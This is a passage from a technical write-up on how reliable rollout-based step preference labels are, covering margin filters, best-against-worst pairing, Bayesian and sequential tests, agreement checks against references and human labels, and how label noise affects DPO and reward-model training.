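$$\text{reversed share}=\frac{\sum_i \Pr(\text{pair } i \text{ kept and reversed})}{\sum_i \Pr(\text{pair } i \text{ kept})}.$$

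A margin reduces both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, because it discards correct labels as well as wrong ones. The table gives both quantities for eight rollouts. Its last two columns mix pairs like A and B with near-ties, in which both success rates are so close to 50% that either response is about equally likely to lead.

| Margin | A and B kept | A and B kept and reversed | Reversed share, all pairs like A and B | Reversed share, half near-ties | Reversed share, 90% near-ties |
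|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 85.7% | 13.7% | 16.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| 0.25 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 9.3% | 27.2% | 44.9% |
| 0.375 | 34.2% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 22.1% | 43.1% |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 40.8% |

If 90% of pairs are near-ties, a margin of 0.5 discards more than 90% of the data and still leaves about 40% of the kept labels wrong. K and m alone cannot bound the share of kept labels that are reversed, because if every pair is a near-tie, half of the kept labels are wrong at any margin. Reversing a near-tie is a smaller mistake than reversing a wide gap, though, because the two responses are almost equally good.

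Near-ties may be common when the candidates are alternative next steps. Backgammon players have long compared moves by playing each position out many times, and *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) reports that the expected values of candidate plays often differ by only about 0.01 points, when a single game is worth one to three. The gaps between language-model steps may be larger or smaller, so a developer has to measure how much the steps' success rates vary.

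A margin also gives some protection against bias. If no bias is larger than β and Δ + m exceeds 2β, the probability that a pair is kept and reversed is at most exp(−K(Δ + m − 2β)²). With β = 0.05, a margin of 0.3 and 100 rollouts, this probability is at most about 1.8% for any gap.

This works only if the margin exceeds the error. When a strong model wrote the rollouts for a weak one, the short route's sampled success rate was 0.2 higher, although the weak model actually did better on the long route. With many rollouts, a margin of 0.25 would drop that pair, but a margin of 0.1 would keep it, almost always with the wrong label.

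### Best against worst

Many developers sample several candidates and pair the two with the highest and lowest estimates. *MASPRM* (2025) trains a scorer for the steps of several cooperating models. It ranks the alternatives at each point in a search tree and pairs up to four from the top with up to four from the bottom. It ignores ties and keeps at most eight pairs per tree.

Pairing the responses with the highest and lowest estimated success rates exaggerates the gap between them, because those estimates are extreme partly by chance. If four responses all have a true success rate of one half and each gets eight rollouts, the expected difference between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.36, although every true gap is zero. The expected difference is 0.20 with two such responses and 0.49 with eight.

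A margin chosen for ordinary pairs is too small for pairs made of the best and worst responses in a group. Two responses that each have a true success rate of 50% have sampled rates that differ by at least 0.25 in 45% of batches. Among four such responses, the highest and lowest sampled rates differ by at least 0.25 in 87% of batches and by at least 0.5 in 29%.

The developer can remove this exaggeration by picking the two extremes from one set of rollouts, discarding those counts, and labeling the pair from a new set. If all four responses have equal true success rates, the one that looked best in the first set leads the one that looked worst by at least 0.25 in only 23% of new sets. The new set covers only two responses, so it takes fewer extra rollouts than doubling the number for all four.

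Tree searches sample some branches more than others. A step whose only continuation failed has an estimated value of zero, while a step with 50 continuations will rarely score that low. The lowest-ranked steps can therefore be mostly those with the fewest continuations.

### Margins on rates and on logarithms

Xiong and colleagues apply their margin to the logarithms of the estimates. They limit the estimates to between 0.001 and 0.999, take the pair with the largest gap at each point, and keep it if the logarithms differ by more than 0.4. This means the better estimate must be more than about 1.49 (e^0.4) times the worse one. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the estimates, but it does affect which pairs pass.

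Their estimates come from weighted rollouts. For plain counts out of eight, the rule gives odd results at the two ends:

- One success against none passes easily, because ln(0.125/0.001) = 4.83.
- Eight successes against six fails, because ln(0.999/0.75) = 0.29.

The lower limit of 0.001 makes the difference as large as 4.83, but it doesn't change the decision. If the developer instead adds one success and one failure to each count, the estimates become 0.2 and 0.1, and their logarithms differ by 0.69, which still passes.

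This is because sampling noise on a logarithmic scale depends heavily on the success rate. With K rollouts and a success rate of p, the logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of roughly √((1 − p)/(Kp)). For eight rollouts, that is about 1.1 at a success rate of 10% and 0.12 at 90%, so a margin of 0.4 is well within the noise at 10% but well outside it at 90%.

The table shows how often two responses with the same true success rate pass each filter with eight rollouts. These figures follow from the binomial distribution, and Xiong and colleagues do not report them.

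| True success rate of both responses | Pass a log margin of 0.4 | Pass a raw margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.5% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 19.2% |

With four candidates that all succeed 10% of the time, the best and worst pass the log margin in 94% of cases.

The log margin makes sense because going from 2% to 10% on a hard problem matters more than going from 82% to 90% on an easy one. For responses that succeed 10% and 2% of the time, it keeps 58% of pairs, of which 12% are reversed. A raw margin of 0.25 keeps 17%, of which 3% are reversed. The log margin therefore keeps many more comparisons on hard problems, but a larger share of them are wrong.

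The ratio requirement has the opposite effect on easy problems. When the worse response succeeds more than about 67% of the time, no better response can reach the required ratio, so the pair is excluded if both rates are estimated accurately. Differences in log odds, the scale Li and Li use for their Q-values, would treat easy and hard problems symmetrically.

### The probability that A is better

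A margin is an indirect measure of how likely A is to be the better response. The developer can calculate this probability directly with Bayes' rule if they can specify a prior distribution for the success rates. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b.

1. Choose a prior, Beta(a, b). Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so it treats every success rate as equally likely.
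2. For a response with s successes in K rollouts, update the distribution to Beta(a + s, b + K − s).
3. Compute the probability that a rate drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's.
4. Keep the pair if this probability, or the corresponding one for B, reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

With uniform priors and a result of six successes to four, A's rate follows Beta(7, 3) and B's follows Beta(5, 5). If f is the density of A's distribution and F is the cumulative distribution of B's,

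$$\Pr(p_A>p_B)=\int_0^1 f_{7,3}(u)\,F_{5,5}(u)\,du = 0.833.$$

So the label "A preferred" has about a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The label is 76% likely to be correct when the result is one success against none, and 90% likely when it is eight against six. The log margin ranks these two results in the opposite order. With a 95% threshold, the rule accepts six against two but not six against three. In the running example, it keeps 17.9% of batches, and 2.9% of the labels it keeps are wrong.

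If the prior is right, requiring a 95% probability that a pair is correctly ordered keeps the expected share of reversed pairs to at most 5%. This guarantee, which no margin can provide, fails if the prior is wrong. In the mixed pool, where nine pairs in ten are near-ties, every result that differs by four or more successes has at least a 97% probability of being in the right order under uniform priors, yet 41% of the labels are wrong. Under independent uniform priors, two responses to one prompt differ as much as responses to unrelated prompts, so near-ties are rare.

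A better prior uses the spread of the true rates, estimated from the data. The variance of the estimates across one prompt's candidates includes sampling noise, which can be estimated by averaging p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) over those candidates. Subtracting this noise from the variance and averaging the result over many prompts gives the spread of the true rates.

Suppose the prior is Beta(12, 12), which has a standard deviation of 0.1 around 50%. A six-to-four result then gives about a 69% probability that the observed order is correct, instead of 83%. A six-to-two result implies an average true gap of 0.125, a quarter of the observed 0.5. If this prior describes how the candidates vary, the calculation needs no extra correction for picking the best and worst of several, because the prior already accounts for extreme scores that arise by chance.

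### Tests, intervals and sampling until the order is clear

A developer who does not want to choose a prior can accept a pair only if the two confidence intervals do not overlap. With eight rollouts, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.97 for six successes and from 0.16 to 0.84 for four, so this pair would be rejected. Only seven successes against none, or eight against at most one, would pass. Such a pair occurs in 0.3% of batches in the running example.

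Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than a 95% test needs to be, because both estimates rarely err by the full width at once. In large samples with similar variances, the intervals separate only when the difference is about 2.8 times its standard deviation, while a direct test of the difference requires about 2 times.

When rollouts come in matched pairs, the difference in success rates can be tested exactly. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and counts the pairs that only one version wins and the pairs that only the other wins. The estimated difference is the gap between these two counts divided by the total number of pairs. The test leaves out pairs that both versions win or both lose, because they don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each has an even chance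 of winning any remaining pair.

In the first batch of the running example, A succeeded six times and B four times. When the attempts are matched in order, A alone succeeds in three rounds and B alone in one. If A and B were equally likely to win each of those four rounds, A would win at least three of them 31% of the time. The test also assumes that the matched pairs are independent, and the paper notes that repeated seeds on one task may not be.

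Testing several pairs raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so the same paper uses Holm's correction. This multiplies the smallest of n error probabilities by n, the next by n − 1, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. For example, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first pair passes at the 5% level.

The remaining option is to keep sampling until the order is clear. This saves rollouts on easy comparisons, but each look at the data is another chance to stop on a fluke. With five evenly spaced looks, each using an ordinary 5% test, the chance of declaring a difference between responses with equal success rates rises to about 14%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

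Splitting the permitted error α among the looks solves this. The developer checks after 8, 16, 32 and so on rollouts per response and allows an error of α/(j(j + 1)) at the j-th look. These amounts add up to at most α, since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. By Hoeffding's bound, the developer may stop at the j-th look, after n rollouts from each response, if the estimates differ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(j(j+1)/\alpha\big)}{n}}.$$

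| Rollouts per response | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference needed to stop, α = 5% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

In the running example, sampling ends by 256 rollouts per response in more than four out of five cases. If the gap were known in advance, a fixed 75 rollouts per response would be enough.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that can check the results after every sample. It decides whether the value of a position in a game tree reaches a stated threshold. It stops when the results fit the leading answer better than its opposite by a required factor, which grows very slowly with the number of samples to offset the added risk of error from repeated checks. The same stopping rule works for comparing two responses. With a 5% error rate, it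 would take about 770 rollouts from each response in the running example, because the required factor is cautious at ordinary sample sizes.

Both rules bound the chance of stopping with the wrong answer, but neither is guaranteed to stop. If two responses have the same true success rate, sampling will usually continue forever, so a developer needs to cap the number of samples and count the pair as a tie if it reaches the cap.

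### What the filter removes

As estimates improve, a fixed margin becomes less likely to keep pairs whose true gap is smaller than the margin. A margin of 0.25 keeps the pair A and B, whose true gap is 0.2, in 58% of batches with eight rollouts, about 31% with 64 and about 13% with 256. With perfect estimates, it would never keep the pair. A margin meant to guard against noise therefore has to shrink as K grows, roughly as 1/√K.

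Requiring a minimum margin between sampled success rates removes close comparisons first, including some that a developer would want, such as a comparison between two sound steps when one is slightly more reliable. It also removes hard problems, since most of their candidates tie at zero. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 85%.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this loss in reinforcement learning, where the training signal comes from comparing a group of eight attempts at the same task. Groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds give no signal, so the usual method drops them. Groups with one or seven successes remain but contain only seven pairs of a success and a failure, compared with 16 in an evenly split group. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software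 tasks in batches of 64 groups, an average of 26 groups per batch remained after filtering.

They recover some of the lost groups by changing where the attempts start. When most attempts fail, new ones begin partway through a successful attempt, and when most succeed, partway through a failed one. This raised the number of usable groups per batch to about 37, and the model reached the ordinary recipe's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. They did not test preference pairs. The method would carry over to step comparisons, but the steps compared would come from a different point in the solution.

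### Whether wide margins make better training pairs

A wide margin may not select the pairs a model learns most from, even if it makes labels more reliable. The experiments on this question score whole responses with a reward model or a rating model instead of counting successful rollouts, so they are better evidence about the value of wide gaps than about rollout noise.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from four models, scored them with a reward model, and tried 21 ways of choosing the pair. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model.

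Pairs with a narrow gap in reward did badly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward with a rejected response one standard deviation above it gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.6%. Using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean raised this to 48.2%. Pairing the best response with the worst, which gives the widest gap, scored about 3 points below that. Increasing the number of samples from five to 200 brought no steady gain for these best-against-worst pairs and often made the results worse.

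Pairs of the best and worst responses also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues suspect reflects overfitting. They recommend pairing the highest-reward response from all the samples with the lowest of five random samples, which is meant to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed rewards, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule's success suggests that the rejected response's exact position matters less than avoiding the very lowest one.

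In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate each response and kept pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. As the minimum margin rose, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, while the length-adjusted win rate moved by at most 2.4 points. A training set 82 times smaller did nearly as well, which could mean that each wide-margin pair is more useful for training or that most of the larger set was redundant. At the widest margins, the rejected responses were very poor. They ran each setting only once, also used GPT-4o as the judge, and did no run without a filter, so the experiment does not show that a margin helps.

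The theoretical arguments are also mixed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that clearly separated pairs give a less noisy DPO gradient. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves results about how chosen and rejected responses affect training, and concludes that selecting for clear preferences is not enough. If the pairs contain no very good responses, DPO has no direct signal to make such responses more likely, even if the pairs have a wide gap between a mediocre response and a terrible one.

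A pair that is clear to the developer may already be easy for the model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit rewards in the DPO loss to select pairs that the model barely separates, and reports better results than margin-based selection. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model and training setup as well as the data.

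*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by scoring each pair as the size of the reward model's gap minus the size of the implicit gap of the model being trained. The highest scores go to pairs with a large gap under the reward model and a small one under the model being trained. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested, and it also beat selection by either gap alone.

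They subtract the sizes of the two margins and ignore their directions because some labels are wrong. In one of their examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points ahead, while the language model put the correct one 5.5 ahead. A score that kept the signs would add the two margins to get 11.7, nearly seven times its average, and would rank this mislabelled pair among the most valuable in the dataset. Their score gives the pair 0.7, below its average of about 1.3. Rollouts carry the same risk, because if a developer looks for pairs on which the success counts strongly contradict the model, lucky counts and verifier errors will be among the first found.

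## How often labels agree in working training pipelines

The error rates in the examples above follow from success rates chosen for illustration. In a working pipeline nobody knows the true rates, so researchers check their labels against something else, such as a larger batch of rollouts or a person's judgment of each step. These checks measure quantities related to the share of labels that match the true order, but none measures that share exactly.

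### Eight rollouts per step

Xiong and colleagues train a language model to reason at two levels. A planner writes a short description of the next step, and an executor writes the step itself. Both use the same base model, with a small set of extra weights switched on for planning. Both learn from step-level preference pairs, so sampled success rates determine which plans and which reasoning steps the model learns to prefer.

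| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rollouts per candidate | 8 |
| Rollout model for MATH500 (competition mathematics) and BoardGameQA (logic with conflicting rules) | a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
| Rollout model for AIME24 and GPQA | the base model |
| Prompts | about 3,000 in each of four rounds |
| Steps examined per prompt | 4 |
| Margin | 0.4 between the logarithms of the estimates |

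With a planning pair and a reasoning pair at each step, one round involves about 24,000 comparisons. Each comparison has two candidates with eight rollouts each, so the round takes about 384,000 rollouts. Using 75 rollouts per candidate, the number Hoeffding's bound requires for a gap of 0.2, would raise the total to about 3.6 million.

The main text gives two candidates for each step, but the appendix gives four. The number matters because the pipeline pairs the two candidates whose estimates are furthest apart, which exaggerates the gap. If every candidate has a true success rate of 50% and each estimate is the fraction of eight rollouts that succeed, the chance that a pair passes the log margin rises from 49.5% with two candidates to 87.4% with four.

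The labels are at least good enough to train on. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model averaged 42.2% across the four benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning in the two-level format and 66.1% after preference training with step-level DPO. With standard DPO instead, it averaged 55.3%. These gains suggest that the step labels are informative, but they don't measure how many are wrong, because a model can improve even when many of the labels it trains on are reversed.

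### Agreement with a larger sample

To check the labels, Xiong and colleagues generate 100 preference pairs for each value of K, applying the same margin as in training. They then re-estimate both candidates' success using 16 rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter base model as a reference. A label agrees with the reference if the preferred candidate also has the higher reference estimate. They plot the agreement rates for all four benchmarks but do not give the values in the text. In their conference slides, they conclude, "Preference pairs quickly become reliable with a few rollouts."

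The test has the advantage of covering only pairs that pass the filter, which are the pairs the model trains on. But 100 pairs is a small sample. If 80 of them agree, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If two values of K are tested on separate samples of this size, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points in their agreement rates could easily be chance.

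Agreement can also be well below or well above the share of correct labels. Suppose a share a of the labels prefer response A, and the reference puts A ahead with probability r and B ahead with probability s. If the reference rollouts are independent of those behind the labels, then

$$\text{agreement}=a\,r+(1-a)\,s.$$

The two probabilities add up to less than 1 because the reference can tie, which counts as disagreement. The table shows the results of this formula for labels from eight plain rollouts per response, with ties dropped. The reference uses 16 fresh rollouts per response from the same model.

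| True success rates under the rollout model | Labels that match the true order | Labels that agree with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% and 2% | 88% | 64% |
| both close to 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 90% and 70%, where the target model has the opposite order | 10% | 81% |

In the running example, even perfect labels would reach only 84% agreement, because the reference fails to put A ahead in 16% of batches. On the hard problem, the labels are slightly better but agreement is lower, because 16 rollouts per response leave the two responses tied 22% of the time. Low agreement on a hard benchmark can therefore come from a weak reference instead of weak labels.

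The last row uses the two valid routes from the earlier example. The strong model writes both the rollouts and the reference, but the developer is training the weak model. Most labels rank the short, difficult route higher, and most match the reference. But the weak model does better on the long route, so nine labels in ten are wrong. More reference rollouts from the strong model would raise the agreement further but wouldn't correct any labels.

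This matters more for some of Xiong and colleagues' benchmarks and trained models than for others. On MATH500 and BoardGameQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the rollouts and the larger model provides the reference, so agreement tests whether the two rank steps alike. If the reference is the Llama model they also train, it is the right standard for that model at the start of training. It is less suitable for the two Qwen models, for which different steps may be easy, and for any model that several rounds of training have changed.

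On AIME24 and GPQA, the base model appears to supply both the labels and the reference. Agreement then measures only whether two sets of estimates from the same model match. That is enough if this model is also the target and the verifier makes no mistakes, because only sampling errors remain. Agreement cannot reveal a faulty verifier on any of the four benchmarks, since both sets of estimates count a rollout as a success when its final answer is right.

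Xiong and colleagues also test whether K affects the finished model. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they generate the same number of pairs for each K and train for four epochs. They conclude that their setting gives comparable accuracy on MATH500 and AIME24 with much less computation. This supports using eight rollouts in their pipeline, although the test could miss a modest loss in accuracy. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so consistently solving one more adds 3.3 points, and they report uncertainties of 1 to 2 points for their trained models' scores on it. Because the number of pairs is fixed, the test also doesn't show whether a developer with a given total of rollouts should prefer more pairs or cleaner ones.

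The survivability test described earlier compares rollout models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, both trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The two are about equally accurate, but the larger is much slower. Xiong and colleagues take the similar accuracy as evidence that the small model gives comparable preference quality. However, the test doesn't compare candidates with each other, so a rollout model can do almost perfectly on it and still produce many reversed pairs.

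### Rollout labels against human step labels

Rollout labels can be checked against human judgments of single steps, which don't share the rollout model's weaknesses. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared rollout labels with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. They tested four rollout models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen.

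Each model labelled steps by the at-least-one rule with eight rollouts per step, so the predicted error was the first step after which all eight failed. Ding and colleagues compared the position of the predicted error with the human label and related mismatches to the model's self-confidence. They define self-confidence as the model's success rate on the problem from scratch, estimated from 16 attempts.

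Predictions that came too early were concentrated on problems where self-confidence was low, because the at-least-one label marks a valid step as wrong when every rollout from it fails. If a model has a 20% chance of finishing correctly after each of five valid opening steps, all eight rollouts fail after a given step 17% of the time. About 60% of such solutions would therefore appear to contain an error in those five steps.

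The more capable Qwen model placed errors too late mainly on problems where its self-confidence was high, because it could repair a wrong step and still reach the answer. The Llama model's late predictions were spread more evenly. When a model found an error on a high-confidence problem but misplaced it, the prediction was usually late and often only a step or two from the human label. Across all kinds of mistakes combined, high-confidence problems had the smallest share of wrong labels.

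A rollout model has no single error rate, because the rate changes with the problem and the two kinds of mistake change in different ways. When both occur in one pair, a valid but difficult step gets too low a score, a slip that the model can repair gets too high a score, and the slip ranks first. In the earlier three-step example, the weak model scores the valid step at 20% and the slip at 40%.

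Human step labels can only partly test whether candidate steps are ordered correctly. They record whether a step is logically correct, not how likely the target model is to succeed from it, and ProcessBench marks errors within one solution instead of comparing alternative next steps. If two candidate steps are both valid, the labels tie them even if the target model succeeds far more often from one. The labels would help most with pairs in which one candidate contains an error.

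### Correcting for the rollout model's ability

Ding and colleagues use self-confidence both to choose data and to adjust labels. They accept right-answer solutions to high-confidence problems as correct without checking the steps, since few of these contain hidden errors. They run rollouts only on wrong-answer solutions to such problems. This saves much computation, since checking a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 rollouts. The drawback is that the training data contains few problems that are hard for the rollout model.

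They also replace the yes-or-no label with a softer one near the predicted error, where late predictions are most likely to have missed the true one. If c is the estimated success rate after a step and SC is the model's self-confidence on the problem, the new label is

$$\hat c=\min\!\left(\frac{c}{\mathrm{SC}},\,1\right).$$

Sun and colleagues use the same ratio, but with a cutoff of 0.5. Ding and colleagues apply the soft label within two steps of the predicted error and keep the ordinary label elsewhere. The division is meant to give strong and weak rollout models similar labels for the same step.

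If the ratio were used to rank candidates, it would have less effect than this purpose suggests. SC is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it cannot reverse the order of two candidates, but capping the ratio at 1 can create ties. If the model solves the problem from scratch 45% of the time, candidates with success rates of 70% and 50% both get a label of 1, even though their true rates differ by 20 percentage points.

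Two models can still produce different orders after the correction. In the three-step example, suppose the weak model solves the problem from scratch 45% of the time and the strong model 78%.

| Candidate step | Weak model's corrected label | Strong model's corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Short, difficult route | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Long, routine route | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Long route with a slip | 0.89 | 0.77 |

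The labels are closer in overall level, but the models still rank different responses highest. A reversal depends on which of two approaches to the problem is harder for a given model, and self-confidence measures only how hard the whole problem is for that model.

The correction was designed for training a process reward model, and the whole method works well for that purpose. Ding and colleagues report that, using labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model alone, they raised their reward model's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. This score combines how well the reward model finds errors and how well it recognises correct solutions. They also report that annotation took 6% of the computation the usual method needs. Part of the gain may be specific to ProcessBench, since they used the same benchmark to analyse label noise. On a separate test, in which the reward model chooses among eight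 answers, it performed about as well as one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels.

### One or two judged debates per speech

Some tasks have no known answer to score rollouts against, so a judge's opinion is used instead. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model defend different answers over two turns. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, sees only the debate and the passages quoted in it, and estimates the probability that each side is right.

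They built preference pairs by branching the debate. At each turn, one debater writes two alternative speeches while its opponent writes one. Two turns produce four transcripts and three pairs, one of opening speeches and two of closing speeches. Each speech in the opening pair is scored by the judge's average confidence across the two transcripts that contain it. Each speech in a closing pair appears in only one transcript, so its score is the judge's confidence in that transcript.

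Judging a closing speech only once is less of a problem than scoring half a mathematical solution from one rollout, because nothing comes after the speech. The two closing speeches also face the same opposing speeches. Luck matters more for the opening speeches. The two transcripts that follow an opening share the opponent's reply, so averaging them reduces the noise from the debater's own closing speech but not from that reply. If the confidences for the two transcripts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as 1.3 independent confidences.

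Arnesen and colleagues do not turn these scores into a plain winner and loser. If the two speeches have average confidences C₀ and C₁, the training target is the probability

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma(C_0-C_1)\big),$$

with γ = 7 for debate. Confidences of 0.80 and 0.50 give a target of 0.89, and 0.55 and 0.50 give 0.59. When noise reverses a close pair, the model therefore gets a weak push in the wrong direction instead of a full one.

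After one round of training, models trained on two other versions of this soft label beat a standard DPO model in 71% and 67% of debates, and the model trained on the version above narrowly beat both. All of these models used the judge's scores, so the comparison is good evidence that the size of a difference can be worth keeping even when one or two judgments determine it. The win rates don't show how often the preferred speech was truly better.

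The judge's own faults are harder to remove, since a speech that exploits them gets a high score every time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore had an untrained GPT-4o judge the finished models as well. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debating model, but only 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The second judge is a useful test for shared bias, which repeated sampling can't detect. However, this comparison ranks whole models, so individual pairs of speeches could still be in the wrong order. The two judges also come from the same company and may share some faults.

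Unlike this design, the later pipeline of Xiong and colleagues uses known answers instead of a judge, samples eight continuations instead of one or two, discards close pairs, and goes back to plain labels.

### Measuring the order directly

A direct test would estimate the true success rates of the responses in a sample of training pairs, precisely enough to see which labels are wrong. For a pipeline with eight rollouts and a margin, the test could run as follows.

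1. Fix the target model, its instructions and sampling settings, and the verifier. Run the ordinary pipeline on many problems and take 400 of the pairs it keeps, at most one per problem so that the pairs are independent.
2. Draw 1,000 fresh rollouts from the target model after each response, leaving out the ones that selected the pair.
3. If a different model wrote the original rollouts, draw 1,000 from that model too.
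4. Have people check a sample of the verifier's decisions for both responses in a pair, and compare the two error rates.

By Hoeffding's bound, 1,000 rollouts per response will order a pair correctly with at least 95% probability if the true success rates differ by 0.055 or more. Pairs with smaller measured differences should go into a separate category, since labeling them correct or reversed would mostly reflect noise. If 15% of all 400 pairs are reversed, the 95% margin of error on that percentage is about 3.5 percentage points.

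The two large samples show why a label is wrong. If the label disagrees with the rollout model's large sample, the eight original rollouts misordered the steps by chance. If it agrees with that sample but disagrees with the target model's, the two models rank the steps differently. If the human check finds errors mainly on one side of a pair, the verifier is the likely cause.

This test needs 800,000 rollouts from the target model, slightly more than one training round with four candidates per step. A developer who cannot run that many can still estimate how much better the preferred responses are on average. Sixteen fresh rollouts per response are too few to order most pairs, but the difference between the two estimates is unbiased for each pair, and its noise averages out over 400 pairs. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, 12,800 rollouts give the average gap in favour of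 the preferred response to within about 0.03. An average near zero would mean that the labels are no better than chance or that the paired responses are almost equally good. Running the same test on a random sample of discarded pairs, labelled by their original estimates, would show whether the margin selects pairs with wider true gaps or mostly pairs whose estimated gaps were widened by chance.

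## What wrong labels do to the trained model

A model can learn the right order from a dataset with many wrong labels, because the correct labels usually outnumber them. Whether it does depends on how many labels are wrong, whether the errors follow a pattern, and which loss the developer uses. Even when every label is correct, a model can learn a wrong order.

### The share of wrong labels in a dataset

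The chance that sampling noise reverses a label depends on the gap Δ between the two success rates. If ε(Δ) is that chance, the expected share of wrong labels in a dataset is its average over the gaps that occur there:

$$\bar\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[\varepsilon(\Delta)\big].$$

This average falls much more slowly with extra rollouts than the error for any single pair. Suppose that the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, where a negative gap means that response B is better. Sampling adds roughly normal noise with standard deviation n = √(v/K), where v is about 0.5 when both success rates are near one half. A label is wrong when the noise outweighs the gap and has the opposite sign. If one plots the gap against the noise, each in units of its own standard deviation, those cases fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(n/s). Their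 share of the full circle is

$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{n}{s}.$$

The table gives the results for s = 0.2, which makes the average size of a gap 0.16.

| Rollouts per response | Wrong labels | Average true gap of the mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.5% | 0.105 |
| 32 | 17.8% | 0.068 |
| 128 | 9.6% | 0.038 |
| 512 | 4.9% | 0.019 |

For a pair of responses with a fixed gap in true success rate, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially as K grows. Across a whole dataset, quadrupling K only about halves the share of wrong labels, because some gaps are always smaller than the noise. The remaining errors also matter less as K grows, because they affect pairs whose true success rates are increasingly close.

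*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contains a similar calculation for human labels. A person picks the better response with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is now the difference in reward and b measures the person's reliability. If rewards for one prompt are normal with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on the product bs. For bs = 1, the paper's formula gives 72.5%. The paper reports 67.5% because it uses the variance of one reward, but the difference between two independent rewards has twice that variance.

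In both calculations, more varied responses reduce the error, as more careful labelling does. For rollouts, doubling the spread of the success rates reduces the error as much as quadrupling K. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, pairing responses to different prompts makes labels more accurate because the gaps are wider. This helps little with success rates, since a gap between two problems mostly reflects which problem is easier. The unmodified DPO loss also cannot use such pairs, because Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt.

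### Errors that cancel and errors that teach

Let y be +1 if response A is truly better and −1 if B is. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else, the expected label is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y]=(1-\varepsilon)\,y+\varepsilon\,(-y)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,y.$$

As long as the error rate ε is below one half, the expected label shrinks but keeps its sign. At an error rate of 28.5%, it is 43% of its noise-free value.

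Because most pairs receive only one label, errors can cancel only across pairs that have something in common. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, the better response checks its result and the worse one does not. In 250 of these pairs, the worse response also contains a confident stock phrase. A reward model gives one score for checking and another for the phrase, and we fit these scores to the labels using the Bradley–Terry model. Both datasets below contain 200 wrong labels.

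| Where the 200 errors fall | Score for checking | Score for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| At random, 20% of each group | 1.39 | 0 |
| 150 in the 250 pairs with the phrase, 50 in the other 750 | 2.64 | 3.04 |

Without errors, the score for checking would grow without limit. Random errors lower that score and teach the model nothing about the phrase. From the other dataset, the model learns to score the phrase higher than checking, and more data with the same pattern would only reinforce this. Both datasets have an overall error rate of 20%, so a developer can't use that rate to tell which one they have.

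Sampling noise from fresh rollouts causes mostly random label errors. A verifier or rollout model that is biased toward some feature of the text causes systematic errors.

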